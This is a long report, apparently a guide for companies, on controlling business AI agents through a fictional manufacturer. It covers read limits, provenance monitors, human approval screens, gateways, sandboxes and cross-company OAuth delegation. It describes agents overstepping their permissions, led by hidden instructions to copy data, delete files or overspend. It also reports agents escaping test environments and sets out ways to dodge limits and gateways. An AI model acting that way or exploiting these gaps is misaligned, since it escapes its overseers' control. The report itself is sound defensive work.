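Suppose the manufacturer allows reads of up to 50 different customers per task. The system keeps a list of the customers read so far. When an agent asks for a customer, the system allows the read if that customer is already on the list or the list has fewer than 50 names, and it adds any new customer in the same step. A read repeated after a lost connection doesn't count again, because the customer is already on the list. The system refuses the fifty-first customer. If the count restarted with every session, the agent could read all 200 customers in four sessions.

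Counting the records an agent opens is a crude test, because a service team may have good reason to open 200 on a busy day. A better test is based on what the agent produces. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records, for each new file, everything the agent used to write it and where those inputs came from. A list built from 200 records would trace back to 200 customers, while a reply to one complaint should trace back to one. The manufacturer could require approval for any file that traces back to more than 20 customers. The monitor would sometimes flag harmless files, because it treats every input as if it might have been copied.

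The reads can also be spread over two vendors. The customer-records agent reads 100 customers' records in vendor B's product, and the finance agent reads the invoices of 100 other customers on cloud C. The office assistant collects both sets of answers in one list. If each platform has a limit of 150 customers, neither limit is exceeded, even though the list covers 200.

Sharing totals would not fully solve this, because two counts of 100 could mean anything from 100 to 200 different customers, depending on how many appear in both. To find out, the manufacturer needs the customers' identifiers from both platforms, which creates another sensitive database to protect. It could instead divide the limit in advance, as with the monthly credits, and give each platform 75. The ancestry check works only if vendor B and cloud C send labels with their answers and vendor A's product preserves them.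 Otherwise, the assistant's list will appear to come from two ordinary messages.

Splitting a payment is easier to catch than splitting a bulk read. Forrester describes products that tie each payment to an invoice number and accept only one payment per invoice, but a bulk read has no equivalent of the invoice number.

### Which actions a person should approve

Companies often respond to these difficulties by having a person approve the agent's actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "allow" without reading, as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval.

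The time it takes to approve actions supports Microsoft's argument. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people given well-organised, relevant evidence took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, approving 1,000 invoice matches would take over nine hours, while approving 20 unusual ones would take 11 minutes.

Approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, send money or data outside the company, or go beyond the permissions the user granted. At the manufacturer, these include releasing a payment, changing a supplier's bank details and mailing a customer list. Staff can reverse a wrong invoice match before payment, so spot checks are enough there. Zhou and Zhang add that one approval can cover several calls that carry out the same decision, as long as the conditions of the approval still hold.

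### What the approver has to see

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so a request that shows only this step looks harmless.

They recommend that the screen quote the user's original restriction and show the exact action, taken from system records instead of the agent's description. The screen should also state the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. They tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen, who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe.

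| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

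Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

These volunteers always saw correct statements of the effect. In a separate test, the monitor that would have to produce those statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a company should block clear violations automatically and leave doubtful cases to people.

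Missing information can also mislead an approver. In another of Forrester's cases, an agent recommends a supplier for its low cost and fast delivery but omits pending litigation and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves. For recurring decisions like this, the manufacturer could set a list of facts that the screen must show and take them directly from its own records. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the action can be undone.

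### Evidence on approval fatigue

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on a mode that approves everything, some of them to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on files. The reports show how approval fails, but not how often, because they leave out cases in which it worked.

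A person who approves the same action many times may be tired or under deadline pressure, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. Software that stops asking for approval after someone approves an action 20 times in a row could therefore be relying on careless approvals.

Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money.

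The standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than requiring approval for every action did. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't establish why this group approved more. But it suggests that a company should set some fixed rules, such as "agents never change supplier bank details", instead of leaving every decision to whoever is using the agent.

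Both experiments were short. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so they offer little evidence of how an accounts clerk would perform after approving agents' payments every day for a year. Attackers may also try to cause fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

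Even a careful approval protects the company only if it applies to the exact action the approver saw. If a manager approves a credit of €800 and the agent then changes the amount or the customer, the system that issues the credit has to detect the change and require a new approval.

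## Choosing where the rules are enforced

A limit works only if it has an enforcement point, a place where a system checks a requested action and can block it. The fictional manufacturer could enforce its €500 limit on agents' credits in at least four places: the vendor's console for the agent requesting the credit, one large vendor's management product that also covers other vendors' agents, an independent identity provider or gateway between the agents and the accounts system, or the accounts system itself.

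### Listing, seeing and blocking

Vendors use words such as "govern" and "control" for three different things: listing agents, showing what they do, and blocking actions before they happen. In the earlier case of the €400 credit, the manufacturer could use a list to find out that the finance agent exists and who owns it. An activity log would show the credit, perhaps seconds later, but the money would already be gone, so only a block would prevent the loss.

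Lists, logs and blocking also differ in what they need from the agent's platform. A list needs only an occasional export, while a log needs a steady supply of records. Blocking requires every request to wait at a checkpoint, and another vendor's platform has to allow that. This is probably why products that cover other vendors' agents usually start with lists. Many of these products can also deactivate or delete an agent, which stops its later actions, but only after someone notices the problem.

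Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst report on 23 products, advises buyers to distinguish how much of the company a product can monitor from what it can stop. It says that a shared screen does not prove that the product can block actions.

### Each vendor's own console

The best argument for enforcing rules in a vendor's own console is that the vendor has access to the whole conversation. Google's semantic governance policies use this access to check each proposed tool call. A second language model compares the call with the customer's written rules and the user's request, and the call runs only if it fits both (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*).

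In Google's example, a finance agent may send unreleased results only to company addresses. The system lets it email the company's controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete some draft forecasts. The system blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. The file store alone would have had no basis for blocking it, since it would have received a valid token and an ordinary request.

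The feature was still in preview in November 2026. Google warns that the verdicts may vary and recommends a trial that records decisions without enforcing them. The feature also does not check streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece.

A vendor's own console is also easy to set up. Microsoft's *Connect existing agents* explains that agents built with the company's main tools appear automatically in Agent 365, its management product, but customers have to connect other agents.

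### One large vendor's product for every agent

Microsoft's case for extending Agent 365 is that a sales team may build agents in Salesforce, a data team in Databricks and developers in Amazon Bedrock, which leaves security staff with three consoles. With Agent 365, security staff connect each platform once, without changing any agent's code, and work from one list in tools they already use.

Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that agents from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others would also get identities in Entra, its identity provider. It expected to finish adding platforms in December. Microsoft said customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, but did not break this number down by vendor.

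An Entra identity restricts an agent only in services that check it. Suppose an administrator revokes the Entra identity of an agent that runs in Salesforce. Services that rely on Entra would refuse the agent, but it might still read Salesforce customer records under Salesforce's own permissions.

### An independent identity provider or gateway

The identity company Okta argues that a platform's own registry only "governs the agents within its walls", and that teams have good reasons to choose different platforms. Okta's import feature brings agents from Google, Microsoft, Workday and others into the registry that customers use for their employees. Security staff can then assign owners, review access and deactivate agents in one place.

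An identity provider can refuse an agent only when issuing or renewing a token, while a gateway can check every call. For instance, Google's Agent Gateway intercepts an agent's outgoing request and checks it against the customer's policies before passing it on, according to a Google tutorial.

Even an independent product may depend on a large vendor. According to Google Cloud, the security firm Silverfort can approve or block each request an agent makes, but it does so through Google's gateway. Open-source gateways reduce this dependence, though someone still has to run and update them. *From sovereign models to sovereign agents*, a blog post from the software company Solo.io, argues for such gateways on the grounds that customers can inspect the code and move the system elsewhere.

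### Checks at the service that holds the data

An agent's request for a record ends at the service that stores the record, whatever route it takes, so a check there covers agents from every vendor, including supplier D's and unlisted ones. The service can also compare a request with data it stores. For example, the manufacturer's accounts system could refuse any credit that exceeds the value of the customer's order, or a second credit for the same complaint, without needing any information about the agent.

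The drawback is that a company with 20 services has to set up its rules 20 times, in each service's own terms. Some services may also offer only coarse permissions.

### How each arrangement can fail

| Arrangement | What it cannot see | How a request can miss it | What happens when it is down | Who gains commercially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vendor's console | What other vendors' agents do | The agent passes the task to an agent elsewhere | Often that vendor's agents stop too | Each agent vendor, whose customers find it harder to leave |
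| One large vendor's product | Agents on unconnected platforms, and whatever a platform does not export | The agent acts inside its own platform | The list goes out of date, and agents that need its identities may lose access | The large vendor, which sells licences and gets a central position |
| Independent identity provider or gateway | Usually the conversation behind a request | The agent uses an old API key, or two vendors' clouds connect directly | Agents cannot get new tokens, and a gateway blocks everything or lets everything through | Identity and gateway companies, which benefit when customers use many platforms |
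| Check at the data service | Why the agent wants the data, and where the data goes next | The agent uses a copy stored elsewhere, or an employee's login | The data is unavailable too | The service's vendor, which could make access harder for rivals' agents |

Companies have to decide in advance what a gateway does when it fails. If it blocks everything, the factory may stop. If it lets everything through, an attacker has a reason to make it fail. The manufacturer could block payments during an outage but let agents keep reading delivery schedules.

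Staff can close the gateway's main gap by setting services to refuse any request that does not come through it. They also have to connect the agents to the gateway. According to Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway*, developers configure this connection when they deploy an agent, so a team that skips the step could leave its agent outside the gateway.

### What six companies' products can do

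The table shows the position on 5 December 2026. "Not checked" marks a question to ask the vendor, not a missing function.

| Company | Its own agents | Other vendors' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Lists them and shows activity; can block actions that pass through its tooling gateway (preview, April 2026) | Lists them; on some platforms, also shows activity and can delete agents or revoke access (preview, November 2026); blocking of single actions inside other platforms not checked |
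| Google | Can block tool calls and log the decision (preview, November 2026); listing not checked | Can control which outside clients reach agents and tools on Google Cloud; listing not checked |
| Amazon | Can block MCP tool calls through AgentCore; listing not checked | Not checked |
| ServiceNow | Can require a person to supervise an agent; listing and activity logs not checked | Not checked |
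| Salesforce | Exports traces of agents' sessions; listing and blocking not checked | Not checked |
| Okta | Does not apply, since the import feature is for other companies' agents | Lists them, assigns owners and deactivates them; Okta's 2026 announcement mentions no blocking of single actions |

The Amazon and Salesforce entries come from Majid's 2026 comparison of vendors' documents, and the ServiceNow entry comes from The Hacker News's 2025 report. Both sources are secondhand, so a buyer should confirm the entries.

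Microsoft has the widest documented reach over other companies' agents, but mostly at the first two levels. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its Defender security software could evaluate an agent's attempted actions in the tooling gateway and block risky ones before they run. If an agent in another vendor's cloud calls its tools directly, those calls would not pass through the gateway. According to Microsoft's slide presentation *Agent 365*, developers can bring any agent into Agent 365 with a software kit. However, a customer cannot add the kit to a purchased agent whose code it does not control.

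Even the lists have gaps. According to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, administrators imported agents from other platforms by pressing a button, and scheduled imports would come later. An agent created in Amazon Bedrock after the last import would be missing. According to Microsoft's guide to the admin console from the same month, the console showed unpublished drafts only from Copilot Studio.

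Google's products block more, but what they can block depends on where the traffic goes. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes one mode for requests to agents and tools on Google Cloud, and another for requests that agents on Google Cloud send elsewhere. If the office assistant in vendor A's cloud sends a task to the customer-records agent in vendor B's, neither mode applies unless one of those clouds is Google's. For agents that a company hosts itself, Google Cloud's *Networking patterns for self hosted agents* proposes a single proxy that works with whichever framework developers use.

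### The arithmetic of a hub

A management product or gateway that connects all of a company's platforms is a hub. Without one, each pair of platforms that work together needs its own arrangement for matching identities, permissions and logs. For *n* platforms, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Five platforms therefore need up to 10 arrangements between them, or five connections to a hub. Adding a sixth platform requires up to five more arrangements, or one more connection to the hub. With three platforms, the maximum is three either way.

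The formula counts every possible pair, but many pairs never interact. The manufacturer's four agents run in four places, which makes six pairs, but only three of those pairs interact. The office assistant communicates with the customer-records agent, the customer-records agent communicates with the finance agent, and supplier D's agent creates orders that the finance agent reads. A hub would need four connections, one more than the manufacturer has now.

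A hub also concentrates failures. Suppose ten pairs of platforms are each linked by a separate connection that works 99.9% of the time. Each connection would fail for about nine hours a year, mostly at different times, and each failure would affect only one pair. An equally reliable hub would also be down for about nine hours a year, and all ten pairs would fail together. Ignoring failures of the hub's own connections, the total disruption is about the same, but during a hub outage staff may have no working route left.

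An attacker could also steal the hub's access to other platforms. In its June instructions, Microsoft asked customers connecting Amazon Bedrock for a key that could list, read, run and delete agents. It also asked for permission to delete agents on Google's platform. Anyone who stole those keys could have deleted agents on both platforms. For supported platforms, Microsoft has since introduced connections that need no stored key, but an attacker who took over an administrator's account in the hub could still use its powers.

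A company that changes hubs has to rebuild every connection, and may have to issue new identities and rewrite its rules. It can limit its dependence on the hub by keeping its own copy of the inventory and rules in a format that other products can read. It should also make sure that staff can still stop each agent from its vendor's console.

A hub makes the most sense for a company with many platforms that interact often. It is easier to justify using a hub to list agents than to block them, because a list that is nine hours out of date rarely stops any work.

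### Enforcement in the agent's running environment

An organisation that runs an agent itself can also restrict the agent's environment. The chipmaker Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform for this purpose on 28 September 2026, after several AI developers reported that agents had escaped from test environments. NVIDIA (2026) compares the approach to web browsers, which became safer when they isolated each page instead of relying on its developer to behave well.

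The main software, OpenShell, is open source. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes four parts, which would work as follows for the manufacturer's finance agent.

1. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment in which the operating system controls the files and networks it can reach. If the agent writes a program and starts it, the same limits apply to that program.

2. When the agent sends a request out of the sandbox, a supervisor program checks it. The supervisor can let the agent read invoices and stop it from changing them, even if both requests go to the same service.

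3. The agent never has the real password or key for the accounts system. The supervisor adds it after the request passes the checks, so a hidden instruction cannot make the agent reveal it.

4. A central gateway manages the policies of many sandboxes. Before staff change a policy, a "policy prover" checks whether the permissions it models stay within a set boundary. If they do not, it gives an example of an action that would cross the boundary.

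An optional part called Sentry runs outside the agent's software, on a separate Nvidia processor, so an attacker who took over the sandbox would still have to defeat that processor. In some of Nvidia's systems, the processor sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model that chooses the agent's actions, so Sentry can cut that connection. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*).

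This is stronger than an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the model cannot override the supervisor's rules. But the supervisor applies only the rules it has, so it would allow the €400 credit under a €500 limit. Google's model-based judge might detect that nobody at the company asked for the credit, but its verdicts are less predictable. The two checks work well together.

The platform's reach is also limited. The manufacturer could put its finance agent in a sandbox if cloud C supports the software, but it does not control the machines that run vendor A's, vendor B's and supplier D's agents. OpenShell can run on other companies' processors, but Sentry needs Nvidia's. Mascellino reports that more than 100 organisations are working with the platform, but that figure may include some that do not use it for live agents.

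Nvidia profits if safety becomes a reason to buy its hardware. In March, when Nvidia had announced OpenShell but not yet the full platform, the analyst Ashley (2026) asked in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* whether OpenShell was an open standard or a product launch. Customers can protect themselves by checking that their policies would still work without the Nvidia-only parts.

### A procedure for choosing

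Most companies will need a mix of these arrangements. The steps below start with the checks that cover the most agents. The thresholds in these steps are rules of thumb.

1. Find the services that hold sensitive data or can move money, and set limits there first, whatever the size of the estate. A company with a handful of low-risk agents can use the vendors' consoles for everything else.

2. Work out what share of the agents suppliers run. If it is more than about half, spend most of the budget on the services those agents use and on contracts, because a hub can do little more than list them.

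3. Count the platforms and the links between them. With up to three platforms, the company's own inventory and the vendors' consoles are usually enough. With five or more, or with hundreds of separately configured agents, a shared list will save staff a lot of work.

4. Buy a gateway for blocking only if sensitive requests have to pass through it. Staff can test this by sending a harmless but forbidden request along every route they know, then switching the gateway off and trying again.

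5. Put in-house agents in a restricted environment if they run code or handle sensitive data.

The manufacturer's most sensitive assets are customer records, supplier bank details and the power to pay. The manufacturer should start with the accounts system, which can enforce the €500 limit, allow only one credit per complaint and block agents from changing bank details. The ordering system can limit supplier D's agent to €5,000 per order, whatever happens inside supplier D.

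The second step changes little, since suppliers run only a quarter of the agents. Four platforms with three links fall between the thresholds in the third step, so the manufacturer can manage with its own inventory for now and doesn't need a blocking hub yet. It could import the agents into its existing identity provider if that costs little. The finance agent should run in a sandbox, because it handles bank details and the manufacturer controls its code.

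One serious remaining risk is that the customer-records agent could pass a list of customers to the office assistant, which can email anyone. That message might never pass through a gateway on the manufacturer's network, because it can go straight from vendor B's cloud to vendor A's. The simplest remedy is to restrict the link so that the customer-records agent can send only a customer's name and a proposed meeting date. If vendor B's product can't do this, the manufacturer should remove the link and let its sales staff book the visits.

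## Carrying identity and permission into another organisation

The fictional manufacturer builds a shipping agent on cloud C that orders transport from supplier D, its logistics company. A dispatcher asks the agent to send 12 pallets to a supermarket's depot for no more than €900. Inside the manufacturer, a token can identify the dispatcher and the agent and include the €900 limit. Supplier D's systems can't use that token, because they don't accept tokens from the manufacturer's identity provider and have no record of the dispatcher.

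The simplest workaround is an API key. Supplier D creates one key for the manufacturer, and the agent sends it with every order. The key shows only that the sender has it, not which employee or agent placed the order or that the order had a €900 limit. If a hidden instruction makes the agent order ten lorries, supplier D has no reason to refuse.

Attestation doesn't solve this either. South points out that SPIFFE relies on knowing and controlling the infrastructure an agent runs on. Supplier D cannot inspect the manufacturer's account on cloud C, so it needs a statement from the manufacturer that it can check without that access.

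### Exchanging one company's token for another's

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can exchange a token from one company's trust domain for an authorisation grant, then exchange that grant for a token from another company's domain. The grant is a short-lived signed document addressed to the second company's authorisation server.

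The two companies must set up trust before the first order. Typically, supplier D's authorisation server stores the manufacturer's public key, or the address where the manufacturer publishes it, along with a rule allowing the manufacturer to issue such grants. An order then works as follows.

1. The shipping agent finds the address of supplier D's authorisation server, either in a document that supplier D's service publishes or in its own settings.

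2. The agent sends its internal token to the manufacturer's authorisation server and asks for a grant for supplier D. The server must refuse if it does not recognise the destination or if company policy forbids the request. It should also check that this agent may use this token, because a thief could otherwise turn a stolen internal token into access to supplier D.

3. The manufacturer's server signs the grant and returns it. The grant has to name supplier D's authorisation server as its recipient. It may name several recipients, but the specification recommends only one, so that supplier D cannot present the grant to a third company.

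4. The agent presents the grant to supplier D's authorisation server and specifies the service it wants to use.

5. Supplier D's server checks the signature, the expiry time and the recipient. It must refuse if it cannot identify the person or account on whose behalf the agent is acting. If its own policy also allows the request, it issues an access token.

6. The agent sends the order with the access token. Supplier D's ordering service only has to check a token from its own authorisation server.

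The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who intercepts it could present it to supplier D. Supplier D can reduce this risk by accepting each grant only once and requiring the agent to authenticate itself. In the specification's example, a grant lasts 60 seconds. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise supplier D's server not to issue refresh tokens, because the agent could use them to keep renewing its access after the dispatcher had logged out or lost permission at the manufacturer.

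The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has approved the specification. In August 2026 it was awaiting final editing before publication as a Proposed Standard. Support in products is less advanced. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) says that Duende, an identity software company, already lets customers build chaining with its extension points but has not committed to more formal support.

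### Letting the company's identity provider vouch for an employee

Chaining leaves many details open. The draft *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) settles them for one common case, in which employees already sign in to an outside application with their work accounts. The application trusts the company's identity provider to establish who is signing in. Under the draft, the identity provider can also vouch for software that needs to use the application on an employee's behalf, by issuing a grant called an ID-JAG. The arrangement is known as Cross App Access.

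Suppose the manufacturer's employees use their work accounts to sign in to supplier D's delivery-tracking service. One employee asks the office assistant where a shipment is.

1. The employee has already signed in to the assistant through the manufacturer's identity provider. The assistant therefore has an ID token, which is a signed statement of who signed in.

2. The assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for permission to read deliveries at supplier D. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this assistant. It then checks whether company policy lets the assistant do this for this employee, and can require the employee to sign in again.

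3. The identity provider returns an ID-JAG, valid for five minutes in one of the draft's examples. It identifies the employee, supplier D's authorisation server, the assistant's client number at supplier D and the permitted scopes.

4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to supplier D's authorisation server and authenticates itself. The server checks the signature, the expiry time and the recipient. It also checks that the assistant is the client identified in the grant, and it finds the employee's account.

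5. Supplier D's server applies its own policy. It may allow everything in the grant, allow less or refuse. If it agrees, it issues an access token, and the assistant looks up the shipment.

In an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications, the employee approves access on a consent screen without involving the company's identity provider. With an ID-JAG, the company decides in advance which applications may connect, and the employee doesn't see a consent screen.

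The method needs an employee's sign-in, so it does not suit an agent that works overnight in its own name. Chaining is more flexible here, and one of its published use cases is an automated software build that needs outside resources. The ID-JAG draft also recommends the method only for clients that can keep a credential secret. It recommends that other clients send the user to a consent screen.

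An ID-JAG might not identify the acting agent, because its actor field is optional. Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for filling and checking that field to later specifications, but warn that the client's identity should not be used in place of the actor's. If vendor A's office software runs several agents under one client number, supplier D may not be able to tell them apart.

Okta, which employs Parecki, says that the Cross App Access token records the chain of delegation and that an agent's permissions can only shrink as it passes them on, "not through policy alone". The draft guarantees neither, because it defines no rules for recording a chain and lets both authorisation servers decide by policy which scopes to grant. Okta's product may do more than the draft requires, but other products that support ID-JAG may not.

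The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft but not finished it. Version 04, from May 2026, was due to expire on 22 November, although working groups often renew drafts.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization in MCP

MCP uses ID-JAG in an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Parecki (2025) proposed the extension in June 2025 in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, and InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reported in July 2026 that it had become stable. The extension is therefore more settled than the IETF draft it depends on, and changes to the draft could still force vendors to update their products.

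If supplier D offers its tracking service as an MCP server, the steps are the same as above. An administrator at the manufacturer approves the server once, for chosen groups or roles. According to Model Context Protocol, employees' AI applications then connect to all their approved servers at first login. This makes it harder for an employee to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

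Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also supports it. The first servers to support it included those of Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma and Linear. The Model Context Protocol group that coordinates adoption says the extension is useful only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorisation server all work together. The manufacturer would have to check all three and then switch on the extension, which is off by default.

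With automatic connection, employees no longer approve servers without reading what they are approving, but an assistant may be connected to a dozen services its user never needs. A hidden instruction could cause the assistant to misuse any of them. Administrators can limit this risk by approving servers for narrow groups instead of the whole company.

Revoking an employee's access at the identity provider stops new grants, but an access token that supplier D has already issued may work until it expires, 24 hours after issue in one example in the ID-JAG draft. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* therefore overstates the effect of revocation when it says that it is immediate across all clients.

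### Verifiable credentials for companies with no connection

Chaining and ID-JAG both require the companies to set up trust beforehand. Suppose supplier D urgently needs a lorry from a carrier it has never used. It could give its agent a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the holder keeps and presents to others. The credential might state that the agent with a certain public key may book one collection for up to €700 before Friday.

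The agent shows the credential to the carrier and proves it has the matching private key. The carrier checks supplier D's signature to confirm what supplier D authorised, without having to register the agent or connect the two companies' authorisation servers first. Some formats let the holder reveal only part of a credential, such as the price limit but not the employee who set it.

As with a decentralised identifier, the carrier still needs someone it already trusts, such as a trade register, to confirm that the signing key belongs to supplier D. It also needs a way to check whether supplier D has withdrawn the credential, and software that can interpret "may book one collection". The carrier decides separately whether to accept an unknown company's agent at all.

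Competing formats make this harder. DeCock calls the landscape "fragmented" and lists three formats: SD-JWT VC, mdoc and the W3C's data model. In summer 2026 the OpenID Foundation and the standards body ISO started a working group to make it easier to work across them. For companies that regularly trade with each other, chaining is probably simpler, because it builds on the authorisation servers they already run.

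### One order across three companies

Supplier D has a regular carrier, so the dispatcher's order can use chaining twice. The carrier has an agreement with supplier D but not with the manufacturer. The table shows what each token or grant might contain.

| | Manufacturer's internal token | Grant for supplier D | Supplier D's access token | Grant for the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Supplier D | Supplier D |
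| Recipient | Manufacturer's own services | Supplier D's authorisation server | Supplier D's agent | Carrier's authorisation server |
| Subject | The dispatcher, by name | "user-83f2" | "manufacturer/user-83f2" | Supplier D |
| Actor | Shipping agent | Shipping agent | Shipping agent | Supplier D's agent |
| Permission | Order transport for shipment 5518 | Order transport for shipment 5518 | "orders:create" | Book collection of shipment 5518 |
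| Price limit | €900 | €900 | None | €700 |
| Condition on data | Use the depot contact's details only for this delivery | Use the depot contact's details only for this delivery | None | None |
| Lifetime | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

When the order leaves the manufacturer, the authorisation server replaces the dispatcher's name with a code. The grant still includes the price limit and the condition on data.

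Supplier D's authorisation server reads the grant and matches the code to the manufacturer's customer account. But the supplier's ordering software has only one relevant permission, "orders:create", so the access token contains neither the limit nor the condition. Every check has succeeded, and the shipping agent can now place a €3,000 order.

Supplier D's agent accepts the order and needs a lorry. It now takes the shipping agent's role and repeats the exchange with the carrier, as Schwenkschuster and colleagues describe for services that have to call another company. The carrier must refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject, and it can't identify "user-83f2", so supplier D makes itself the subject. Supplier D also deliberately changes the limit to €700, the most it will pay the carrier. The carrier's server then issues its own access token for the booking.

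The carrier has good evidence that supplier D authorised the collection, but no independent evidence that the manufacturer wanted it. If an attacker took over supplier D's agent and invented a shipment, the carrier might receive an equally valid grant. ID-JAG would not solve this, because an ID-JAG must not be reused for a further company. Each hop needs a new grant from an identity provider that the next company trusts.

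Two individual drafts, which the IETF has not approved, would give the carrier more evidence. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that tokens include a verifiable record of every delegation, though the carrier would still need a way to check the manufacturer's key. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes carrying evidence of the chain into the next exchange without asking the user to sign in again, but mainly for services that share an identity provider.

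Another difficulty is that the access token for the manufacturer's order will have expired if supplier D's agent takes two hours to find a lorry. The agent can still book in supplier D's name, but then only the shipment number connects the booking to the dispatcher's request.

### Limits that the next system cannot express

The €900 limit disappeared because supplier D's software had no term for it. The chaining specification does not define a format for such details and requires only that the two sides agree on what they mean. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP and A2A standardise only coarse scopes, so they don't supply the missing terms either.

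An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets companies write more precise permissions. The grant for supplier D could include this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "transport_order",
  "shipment": "5518",
  "max_price": { "amount": 900, "currency": "EUR" }
}]
```

The companies still have to agree on what "transport_order" means, including whether the €900 limit covers tax and fuel surcharges. But the extension requires a server to refuse a type it does not recognise, which is safer than ignoring the limit. Under the ID-JAG draft, the outside server also has to report the details it granted. The manufacturer can compare these with its request and stop the order if the limit is missing. Ordinary code should make this comparison, since a manipulated model might skip it.

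If supplier D can't support such permissions, the manufacturer can enforce the limit itself by blocking any order that doesn't state a fixed price. Or it could ask supplier D to cap spending on the whole account.

Large orders may also need a person's approval. Supplier D currently has no good way to verify this and has to rely on the agent's claim that someone clicked "allow". DeCock describes an early draft that would address this, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge. Supplier D's service would refuse the order and return a signed description of what needs approval, which the agent could pass on but couldn't alter without being detected. An authorisation server would then get approval from the right person and issue a token for that order only.

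### Data and activity after the handover

Tokens control requests, but they don't control what a company does with data it has already received. Supplier D can keep the name and phone number of the depot's contact after the access token expires, and no token can stop it from using them to sell its services. The manufacturer can set conditions in its contract with supplier D, but the surest protection is to send less data. A depot code and a shared reception number may be enough for a delivery.

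The manufacturer also sees only part of what happens next. Its authorisation server can log every grant for supplier D, and its shipping agent can log the order and the reply. Neither log shows how many lorries supplier D's agent booked or which other agents saw the order, so supplier D has to report this. Model Context Protocol advertises "one auditable trail across every connector", but the identity provider's trail covers access decisions, not each call that follows.

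### What outsiders learn about employees

A grant can reveal a lot about the person behind a request. The ID-JAG draft recommends including the employee's email address or the outside application's own identifier for them, so that the application can find the right account. Optional fields show when and how the employee signed in. The application can also create an account if its policy allows, so an agent's first request could open an account at supplier D for someone who has never used its service.

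The client that carries the grant can also read it. Parecki and colleagues warn that vendor A, for example, might learn identifiers it would not otherwise receive. A record of earlier actors could also show supplier D which vendors' agents the manufacturer uses.

The manufacturer's authorisation server can remove whatever the recipient doesn't need. In an example from the chaining specification, a bank sends a payment company only a customer's transaction limit, leaving out that the customer has a premium account. DeCock describes a draft that applies the same principle to internal transaction tokens, which may contain details of a company's systems. The internal token stays inside the company, and the partner receives a grant with only the necessary fields.

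Replacing names with codes also helps, especially if each outside company receives a different code for the same employee, so that two suppliers cannot combine their records by comparing codes. Supplier D could still use a permanent code to work out one dispatcher's hours and workload. A new code for every order would prevent this, but supplier D could then no longer set a limit for one person or block one misused account.

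For transport orders, supplier D probably needs only the manufacturer's customer account and an order reference. The manufacturer can keep a private list linking each reference to an employee, in case someone has to investigate. A service that shows personal data, such as an outside payroll system, needs to identify the individual employee.

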